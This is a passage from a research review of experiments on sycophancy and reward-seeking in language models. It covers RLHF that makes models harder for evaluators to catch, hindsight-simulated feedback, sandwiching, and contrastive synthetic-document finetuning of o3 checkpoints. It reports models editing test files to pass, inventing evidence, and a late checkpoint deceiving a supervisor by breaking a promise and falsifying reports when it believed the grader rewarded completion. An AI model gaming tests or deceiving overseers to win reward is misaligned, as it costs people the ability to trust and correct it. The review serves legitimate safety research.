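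They added a baseline with no biography and tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. On TruthfulQA, all three were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than in the baseline. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, the drop for less educated users was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama and not significant for GPT-4. This pattern partly fits approval-prediction, since the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are ones that a novice might like. But the models did so well on SciQ that there was less room for a difference to appear.

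Other details fit poorly with the idea that the model was predicting approval. Claude refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, and some refusals imitated broken English. Raters seem unlikely to approve of such replies. The model may instead have been continuing a stereotype from its training text, especially since the biographies were caricatures.

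Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (*Lost in Translation*, 2026) found a related effect without using biographies. They gave 34 open-weight models writing requests that varied in the fluency of their English. The models did not copy spelling errors, but they did mirror each prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality, and answer quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. Mirroring alone could therefore give some users worse answers, even if the models don't predict what those users would notice.

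A sharper test would adapt the invoice experiment so that the user reviewing the work is either a shop owner who will only reprint the customer's order or a programmer who will try other refunds. Both want every invoice to be right, and both write in the same fluent English. If the model submitted the four-line patch only to the shop owner, it would be difficult to explain that as mirroring or as deference to evidence.

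### The user is not the rater

Even when well controlled, these experiments measure how a model responds to the user in the conversation, who usually had no part in training it. If a model learned that its raters liked agreement, as Chatbot Arena's voters often did, it might agree with every user, including one who will never see the answer. The private-grader result is therefore evidence against the idea that the model works out what its current audience wants, but much weaker evidence about whether it follows the tastes of past raters.

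Agreement may also come from imitating human conversation. Base models are not trained on ratings, but in their training text, people who state an opinion may often get a sympathetic reply. The evidence on base models is mixed. When *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* reran one of the Perez tests, OpenAI's davinci agreed with the user only 54% to 57% of the time, depending on the wording. Yang and colleagues found that three newer base models agreed 71% to 72% of the time on questions from the same collection.

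They followed those models, which have three to eight billion parameters, through each stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. After finetuning on example answers, sycophancy was already at least 92% as high as it would be after preference training. Preference training then raised the score in four of nine comparisons (by 4.2 percentage points on average), lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The largest late increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points in OLMo 3, came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where raters' opinions play little part.

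These results make it risky to assume that a sycophantic model learned the behavior from its own raters. They don't rule out human approval as a cause, because frontier models that had been through preference training wrote much of the finetuning data. A small model could have become sycophantic by copying the kind of answers that those models' raters had liked.

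## Comparing judgments by less and better informed evaluators

Varying the user's opinion reveals little about the raters who trained the model. To study those raters' influence, experimenters can compare two evaluators who know different amounts. For the invoice bug, one might be a reviewer who reprints only the customer's order, and the other a programmer who tries every kind of order. They can use such a pair in three ways, and the hypotheses make different predictions for each:

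| Experiment | Goodness-tracking | Approval-prediction | Habits that earned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Double scoring*: both evaluators judge the same outputs, before and after the reviewer's ratings train the model | Approval from both rises together | The reviewer's approval rises faster | The reviewer's approval rises faster |
| *Split training*: each evaluator's ratings train a separate copy of the model | Both copies submit the sixty-line fix | Only the programmer's copy submits it | Only the programmer's copy submits it |
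| *Evaluator description*: the prompt tells one finished model how much its evaluator knows | Sixty-line fix for both | Patch for the reviewer, sixty-line fix for the programmer | The same submission for both |

Only evaluator description can separate approval-prediction from habit. Most of the evidence comes from the other two designs.

### The approval gap

The *approval gap* is the share of outputs that an evaluator approves minus the share that are correct. Suppose a less informed evaluator's approval rate rises from 60% to 75% during training while correctness stays at 50%. The gap grows from 10 to 25 percentage points, and a better informed evaluator sees no improvement.

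The gap doesn't tell us how often the evaluator is wrong. Here is one way the numbers in this example could arise:

| Per 100 outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, approved | 44 | 48 |
| Wrong, approved | 16 | 27 |
| Correct, rejected | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong, rejected | 34 | 23 |
| Approval gap | 16 − 6 = 10 | 27 − 2 = 25 |
| Evaluator errors | 16 + 6 = 22 | 27 + 2 = 29 |

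The gap is false approvals minus false rejections, while the evaluator's error rate is their sum. An evaluator who tossed a coin for every output would have a gap of about zero here and an error rate of 50%. The gap can also grow because the outputs improve. If an evaluator approves no wrong answers but rejects 10 correct ones because they are badly explained, the gap is −10. Clearer explanations could raise it to zero and remove every error. An experiment should therefore report both the gap and the error rate.

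The comparison also needs a check that the second evaluator is better. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) had AI judges assess the safety of the same items with and without an explanation of the user's request. The explanation consistently helped on one dataset and had no significant effect on another. In *RAudit* (2026), an audit of how models reason, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared discerning under a weaker judge and sycophantic under a stronger one, while Llama 3.3 70B appeared discerning under both. When judges disagree, it is hard to tell which to believe without an answer key.

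### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF changed both approval and correctness. In the first task, Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The answer key came from people who had no time limit.

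In the second task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

These evaluators did not supply the training reward. For the questions, the team used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgments of arguments in this same task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. This rule agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

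| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluator error | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, while the approval gap grew by 11.2 points and evaluator error rose by 7.4. These figures imply about 9.3 more false approvals and 1.9 fewer false rejections per 100 answers, so most of the growth in the gap came from wrong answers that people now accepted.

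Wrong answers were harder to catch after RLHF, although the evaluators made no less effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical, while the trained model's was more convincing. The original coding model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's tests, and their code was harder to read. One of them passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but had a mistake that was easy to spot.

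### What the question-answering result depended on

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models for the question-answering task received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

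The model in training saw little of the passage either. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), but the code cut each one to fit a limit of 482. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not. In their reruns, each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

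They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out which change mattered, they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text was evidently needed for the improvement. But even with the text missing, accuracy no longer fell as reward rose. The older model or the original prompts must therefore have contributed to the original decline, which Chandna and colleagues attribute entirely to the missing text.

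The original team replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. People with little time can't check a long article either, so a reward model without the passage was meant to represent such a rater. The team added that it had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and that popular training software often shortens inputs. This is a reasonable defense of an experiment on badly informed raters. But the paper had presented its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline, and its main text did not say that the reward model was judging answers about a passage it was not given.

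The shortened passages may be the more damaging problem for telling whether a model predicts approval or tracks what is good. Even a model that aimed for correct answers would have had to guess on most of these questions and then argue for its guess.

The programming result is more reliable. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment. They also did not repeat the human study for either task, so nobody knows how the approval gap would change in the corrected question-answering setup. Approval could rise by more than the 23 points that accuracy gained.

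The experiment still shows that training against a rater who checks too little can make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens when the rater and the model both have the information they need.

### Selection without a picture of the rater

A growing approval gap shows that training selected for approval over correctness. This can happen without the model representing its raters, as the earlier example with 60% and 75% approval can show. Suppose a coding model at first writes clear and tangled programs equally often, and half of each kind are correct. The reviewer approves 75% of the tangled programs but only 45% of the clear ones, because their mistakes are visible.

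Average approval is 60% at first. If training makes the model write only tangled programs, approval rises to 75% while correctness stays at 50%. The model never has to consider what a reviewer will notice. Tangled programs earn more reward, so each update makes them a little more likely. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for sycophancy that describes the same process and has no term for what the model knows about its raters.

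Wen and colleagues suggest that their coding model may have learned to predict the tests that people write, because its wrong programs passed tests it had never seen in training. But the training reward used simple tests and the evaluators also wrote simple ones, so a model that had learned to get simple inputs right would pass both. Double scoring can't distinguish these explanations, because it compares the evaluators' verdicts without changing what the model is told about the evaluators.

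### Feedback after the outcome

Split training changes the rater while keeping the task the same. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) does this by varying when the rater gives feedback. In its main setting, a chatbot advises a customer choosing among three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution may be delighted with the conversation and discover only at home that the new television lacks 8K.

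The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation. For the other version, a language model first simulated what happened after the purchase, and the rater saw the simulation before giving feedback. The researchers call this second method *hindsight simulation*. The rater was also a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer in both cases.

They measured how well the customer actually did with a *true utility* score. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,400 and the customer pays $1,750 for another one, the score is 0.8. They put satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1 so they could compare it with true utility.

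| Llama-2-7B after training | Satisfaction | True utility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but did worse than if they had bought nothing. For example, the chatbot claimed that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, while all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common.

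Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to who controls the rater's expectations. Right after the conversation, a rater has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, true utility was still 0.12.

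A study with 200 people then used double scoring. Participants talked to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, rated it immediately, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating (of 5) | Later rating (of 5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

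From first impressions, people could hardly tell the chatbots apart. They would have rated them equally in an ordinary satisfaction survey, although one led to far more regretted purchases.

Even the later ratings could miss bad advice, because participants who bought nothing learned nothing further. A chatbot could talk someone out of buying a suitable television without getting a lower rating for it. Better informed raters can still be wrong, and it may take someone even better informed to notice their mistakes.

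These results show that the choice of rater strongly affects what a model learns. But, as with corrected ratings, the second chatbot could be predicting the approval of its better informed rater. Some of the change carried over to other tasks. After training only on shopping conversations, the model with hindsight feedback averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.44 before either kind of training. The model therefore learned more than a habit about televisions, but it may have learned only a general habit of admitting when something is missing.

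Wen and colleagues ran a smaller comparison of this kind by also training their models directly on correctness. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the increase in wrong outputs that people approved was much smaller. Because the reward depended only on the answer, the question-answering model's explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they weren't sure. So reinforcement learning alone did not make the models as misleading, and much of the effect came from the flawed reward.

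### Sandwiching

In the shop, a program could calculate how well each customer had done. There may be no formula for judging medical advice or legal work, but there are experts. *Sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021, uses experts to check how well non-experts have supervised a model. The name refers to the model's abilities, which lie between those of the two groups.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a protocol. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, for example by training it, questioning it or having it criticize its own answers. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then examine the result and compare it with a model they have supervised themselves. If the non-experts failed, researchers revise the method and start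 again. The goal is a method reliable enough to use when no expert is available to check. Such a method would address *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills.

The full protocol is split training in which one model learns from non-experts' feedback and the other from experts' feedback. Any mistakes that non-experts approve of but experts catch also serve as disagreement cases. If a method makes the non-experts' model match the experts' model on those cases, it has removed much of the reward for exploiting non-experts' ignorance.

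Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant but not train it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The participants answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and questions about QuALITY passages that they had only five minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
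| Best result for the assistant alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who questioned the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone. Some asked about each answer separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. Others asked for quotations they could look up. But participants also came to trust false claims that sounded confident. When their combined vote on an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

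The result probably overstates somewhat how well the method works. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group of five for being too good at the task. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which let people learn which strategies worked, but in real oversight no one could tell them the answers. More broadly, *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

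Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model that writes software requirements, and the study measures success by how close they come to expert supervision. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a related arrangement in which weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

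### Telling the model what its evaluator knows

Split training produces two different models, so it can't show whether either would adapt to a new evaluator. To test that, experimenters need to keep the model fixed and change only what it is told about the evaluator.

Several existing studies come close to this comparison. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad varied the audience in their private-grader test but kept the promise that only correctness would count. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) varied the expertise of someone who repeatedly disagreed with a clinical answer. Over ten rounds, the answer changed in 22.7% of trials when the disagreement had no stated source, 9.7% when it came from a physician and 8.3% when it came from a senior physician. Surprisingly, a physician's disagreement had less effect, but the physician offered an opinion and had no say over the model's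 score. The study therefore measures deference to a source and provides little evidence about how a model would treat an evaluator who knows more.

Mentioning an expert may simply make a model more careful, and a direct test has to account for that. One way is to describe two reviewers who miss different problems. Suppose the shop's invoices have problems with both refunds and sales tax, and the model can fix either one when asked. One reviewer checks refunds thoroughly and never looks at tax, and the other does the reverse. With no reviewer in the prompt, the model leaves mistakes in 30% of refund fixes and 30% of tax fixes.

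| Reviewer in the prompt | If the model is just more careful | If it predicts approval |
|---|---|---|
| Checks refunds only | 20% refund mistakes, 20% tax mistakes | 10% refund mistakes, 30% tax mistakes |
| Checks tax only | 20% refund mistakes, 20% tax mistakes | 30% refund mistakes, 10% tax mistakes |

General carefulness can't produce the crossed pattern in the last column. But the model might take the evaluator's interest in refunds as a hint about what the shop wants, so experimenters would still need the earlier control, which attributes the same interest to someone who will never judge the code.

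If the mistakes stay the same, the result is harder to interpret. The model may be trying to get every invoice right, it may have habits that no description can change, or it may not believe the prompt. Researchers can avoid relying on the prompt by steering the model's activations toward human or automated grading, or by training the model beforehand on documents about its grader.

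## Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

If a model predicts approval, it should behave differently when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research tested this in a study published in July 2026, changing those beliefs while keeping the task the same. They tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (copies saved at different points in its training) and several models with downloadable weights.

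The experiment with 52 planted errors also used documents about graders, but it then rewarded the model for exploiting most of the errors. Højmark's team wanted to measure a disposition that earlier training had produced, so they never rewarded a model for acting on the documents.

Most of their tests concern Python coding style. A programmer can build a list with a for-loop or with a one-line expression called a list comprehension, can put text in single or double quotes, and can have a program catch errors or stop when one occurs. The researchers chose these features because no option is the correct one. In these tests, "good" therefore means what the user or developer wants, and "approved" means what the grader rewards.

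### Why telling the model in the prompt fails

The easiest way to change what a model believes its grader rewards is to tell it in the prompt. The researchers tried this by adding a note to short Python tasks saying that the grader rewarded one style and another party preferred the opposite. A second version swapped the two preferences.

The test worked on models with a known aim. When the researchers instructed a model to please the grader above all, its code followed whichever style the note assigned to the grader. When they instructed it to please users or OpenAI's leadership instead, its code followed the style assigned to that group. Without such an instruction, both the early and the late o3 checkpoint leaned toward the grader's style, but the late checkpoint did not do so more strongly, and in many comparisons it did so less.

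Højmark and colleagues give two reasons to distrust experiments that set up conflicting preferences in a prompt. A model may not believe the prompt's claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops. It may also recognize the conflict as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that. It was seeking approval, yet the test would have counted it as loyal to users. Another model called the stated grader preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

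The researchers selected these transcripts, and cases this clear were rare. More often, the late checkpoint reasoned about the evaluation at such length that nobody could tell what had decided its answer. It had also become less responsive to prompt instructions in general, which would have made its lean look smaller whatever its attitude to graders.

Part of this case against prompts is circular. The researchers expected reward-seeking to grow during training, and they fault the prompt test for not showing the growth their other method found. But the disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong. The stronger evidence against the prompt test is that its results depended on details that should not matter. Models often ignored the note unless another instruction told them to consider everyone's preferences. GPT-5.5 clearly followed the grader when the note was in the developer's message,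 but only weakly when it was in the user's.

Other work confirms that models only weakly believe what a prompt tells them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F. With the fact in its prompt, the model used it in related tasks like programming a smart oven, but often gave it up when another model argued against it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, nearly always named the prompt as its source when it went along with a false fact. On simple questions, it used the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time.

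### Why one implanted belief is not enough

Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which leaves nothing in the prompt for the model to recognize as a test. The documents described what each party prefers but never showed an AI model acting on a preference, because the model might just imitate the example.

In early trials, the researchers took models they had trained to please a known party and used documents to implant a belief about one party's preference at a time. The models' code changed by about the same amount whichever party's preference the documents described, so the test could not identify whom a model was trying to please.

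The models' reasoning showed why. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership and was then trained on documents about a fictional European regulation that required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with European law, so it wrote list comprehensions to please them. The researchers call this *belief transfer*, meaning that a belief about what one party wants changes what the model thinks another party wants.

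Belief transfer can be reasonable. If a company's grader rewards list comprehensions, the company's users may well like them too. A model that starts writing them after learning about the grader could therefore be seeking reward or trying to serve users with the best information it has. The invoice experiment has the same ambiguity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, adds that thousands of documents about list comprehensions might simply make the model think of them more often.

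### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To deal with both problems, the researchers teach two copies of the same model that the grader and users prefer opposite styles, then compare the copies. One copy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops. The other learns the reverse. Both copies read about each style equally often, so mentions alone should not make a style more common in one copy than in the other. A model that has learned that users prefer for-loops also can't be writing list comprehensions to please them.

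The researchers call this *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*. Different dispositions should produce different results:

| What decides the model's style | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | More comprehensions | Fewer comprehensions |
| The users' preference | Fewer comprehensions | More comprehensions |
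| A fixed habit | No difference between the copies | No difference between the copies |

The study includes four *authorities*, meaning parties whose preferences might guide a model:

- The grader is an automated system that scores code during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- The users are the worldwide community of programmers who work with AI assistants.
- OpenAI's leadership represents the developer.
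- European law, in the form of the invented "Digital Code Clarity Act", is a control. It has no natural role in a model's training, so the researchers expected it to have the least influence.

An authority could also win because its documents were longer or more varied. The researchers therefore gave every authority 4,600 documents for each preference. Each set had about 10.2 million tokens, and the sets differed in length by no more than 500 tokens. The researchers also kept the tone and structure similar. Each copy trained once on two opposing sets, for a total of 9,200 documents.

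Take one style, such as list comprehensions. Let $p_{\text{for}}$ be the share of programs that use it when the copy writing them believes that the grader rewards it and the other authority prefers the opposite. Let $p_{\text{against}}$ be the share for the copy with the reverse beliefs. The *contrastive gap* is

$$p_{\text{for}} - p_{\text{against}}.$$

A positive gap means that the grader's preference has more influence than the other authority's, though the other authority's may still have some. The gap would be zero if both had equal influence or if neither had any.

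Percentages make effects look small when a style is already very common or very rare. If a model uses double quotes in 97% of its programs anyway, a grader who likes them can raise the rate by at most three points. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore use log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{for}}}{1-p_{\text{for}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{against}}}{1-p_{\text{against}}}.$$

If $k$ of $n$ programs have the style, they set the share to $(k+1)/(n+2)$ instead of $k/n$. This is called Laplace smoothing, and it keeps the result finite when all or none of the programs have the style.

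Suppose each copy writes 300 programs. The copy whose grader rewards list comprehensions uses them in 240, and the other copy uses them in 150. The gap is 80% minus 50%, or 30 points. In log-odds, it is

$$\log\frac{241}{61} - \log\frac{151}{151} \approx 1.37.$$

If the counts were 297 and 285, the gap would be only four percentage points, but 1.43 in log-odds. The second model usually writes list comprehensions whatever it believes, so this small change is about as strong a sign of influence as the larger change in the first model.

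### Does the gap find the right authority?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They gave the model tasks in which pleasing the grader, the users or the leadership required different behavior, and told it which one to please. They kept only the runs in which it followed the instruction, rewrote its reasoning to remove any reference to it, and finetuned a fresh copy on the edited runs. When asked whom it optimizes for, the grader organism named the grader 99% of the time, the leadership organism named the leadership 94%, and the user organism named the users 82%.

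On short Python tasks, the contrastive gap identified the right authority for all three organisms. For example, when the documents set the grader against users, the grader organism showed a gap of 81 points in the grader's favor. The gap also identified the right authority for the grader and leadership organisms on three more complex sets of tasks, but there the user organism leaned slightly toward the grader.

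The researchers blame the organism rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and its earlier training had taught it to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests. The organism had also learned its role less well than the other two organisms, and it favored the grader less when the researchers gave it more varied training. It favored users more than the original model did on all four sets.

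This explanation is plausible, so a gap in the grader's favor doesn't prove that a model mainly aims to please graders. A model trained to please users can show one too. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence.

### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research provided a more independent check. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, on coding tasks that rewarded passing the tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues ran the contrastive method on these *reward hackers* and on the original models. The table shows the percentage-point gap in list comprehensions in the grader's favor.

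| Model | Against users | Average against users, leadership and European law |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b reward hacker | 83 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 reward hacker | 7 | 15 |

The reward hackers had learned to edit tests, and neither their training nor the new documents connected editing tests with list comprehensions. A habit of editing tests would therefore not explain why gpt-oss-120b now followed its grader's coding style preferences so closely. The training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general. The result with held-back errors was similar, but here nobody had taught the model a list of grader preferences before rewarding it for cheating.

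The result for Kimi K2.5 is much weaker, and on one of the more complex sets of tasks its gap did not clearly grow. Redwood had independently formed the impression that Kimi learned to seek reward more slowly than gpt-oss-120b and reasoned about it less openly, which fits the smaller gap. The documents also concerned OpenAI's graders, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

### The trend during o3's training

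The four o3 checkpoints come from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets present an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

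On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoint in all three pairings of the grader with another authority. The estimated probability of a real increase rounds to 100% for each pairing. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. If training had simply made the model more obedient to anyone mentioned in the documents, we would not expect the gap in the grader's favor to grow so much.

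The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on a standard set of longer programming exercises. In coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the model's tendency to favor the grader over users had probably shrunk, with a 17% chance that it had grown.

Another possible explanation is that the late checkpoint was better at recalling the documents. In the longest pieces of reasoning on the ten ethical sets, it mentioned their content about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. The researchers repeated the analysis using only outputs in which the model had correctly recalled an authority's preference, and the average gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on any of the ethical sets, and none on several. The gap also grew when they compared reasoning of similar length and when they used percentages instead of log-odds.

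Better recall and greater reward-seeking may not be competing explanations. The checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences in their reasoning far more often than anyone else's. A model that thinks about its grader more often during ordinary work has become more reward-seeking in one sense, even if it is no more willing to follow the grader when it thinks about it.

Another possible explanation is that graders are more closely associated with programming than users or company leaders are, so a model that has become better at programming might be more likely to take graders into account. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated with programming, but they have not run the experiment.

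### Breaking a promise

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, but Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice in which one option is plainly worse. They used new documents about tasks that an AI agent cannot complete within the rules. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

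Both copies then faced a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access, each copy had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It could then keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break it and finish.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
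|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

An honest model would keep its promise in both cases, while a model that followed the leadership would break it more often when the leadership wanted the task finished and the grader rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint broke it more often when the leadership wanted the promise kept and the grader rewarded finishing the task. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and decided to deceive the supervisor. The difference between the two copies was also large in a second task, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid a penalty.

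This is the study's best evidence against the idea that the model tracks what is good, because the model's honesty depended on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary safety test could easily miss this, because a late checkpoint that believed it was being graded on honesty would break only 9% of its promises and look fairly trustworthy.

The rates before finetuning complicate the comparison. The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion hardly changed its behavior. The large effect came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest whatever it believed about the grader. Comparing the two copies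 cancels this effect if it is equally strong in both, but we can't infer from the 40% and 24% how often the original early checkpoint would have broken its promise.

### How deep the implanted beliefs go

These results all depend on the finetuned models really holding the implanted beliefs. Researchers usually say that a model believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true in many different situations. Slocum and colleagues measured this by checking whether the model used an implanted claim in distantly related tasks, whether it defended the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for known truths.

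Synthetic document finetuning did well on all three measures when the implanted claim was reasonably plausible. Models kept most implanted beliefs even when the prompt warned them that they had just been finetuned on something false. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge held up less well. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

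The researchers could also detect many implanted beliefs from the model's activations. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true, but a probe trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements succeeded for all but the most plausible claims. That probe may have detected something other than disbelief, such as the documents' unusually frequent expressions of surprise. Even so, a capable model might be able to use the same clues to work out which of its beliefs were implanted.

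A company mandate about quotation marks is odd but hardly contradicts basic knowledge. To look for signs of disbelief, Højmark and colleagues had other AI models scan about 80,000 outputs from their finetuned models, then reviewed the most suspicious ones. They found only one in which a model suspected that the information about the grader was fake, though the scan would miss any doubts a model didn't write down. In that output, a reward hacker wondered whether the information was a "red herring" but still used the grader's preferred quotation marks.

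Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, show that a belief can pass such tests and still lack the expected effects. Their experiment starts from the finding that teaching a model to cheat on coding tasks can make it misbehave much more widely. Describing the cheating as acceptable in the training prompt largely prevents this. Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief implanted beforehand would work as well as the prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests.

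The model appeared to accept this view. It spoke well of cheating, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. The researchers then rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks, and the belief apparently made its misbehavior worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models with the implanted belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehavior in separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without it.

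Other documents worked as intended. Jose and Stastny trained a model on texts that linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model did not make. After learning to cheat, this model judged actions that way more often. They conclude that documents can create a new association but may not override an old one, such as a link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model in one training environment.

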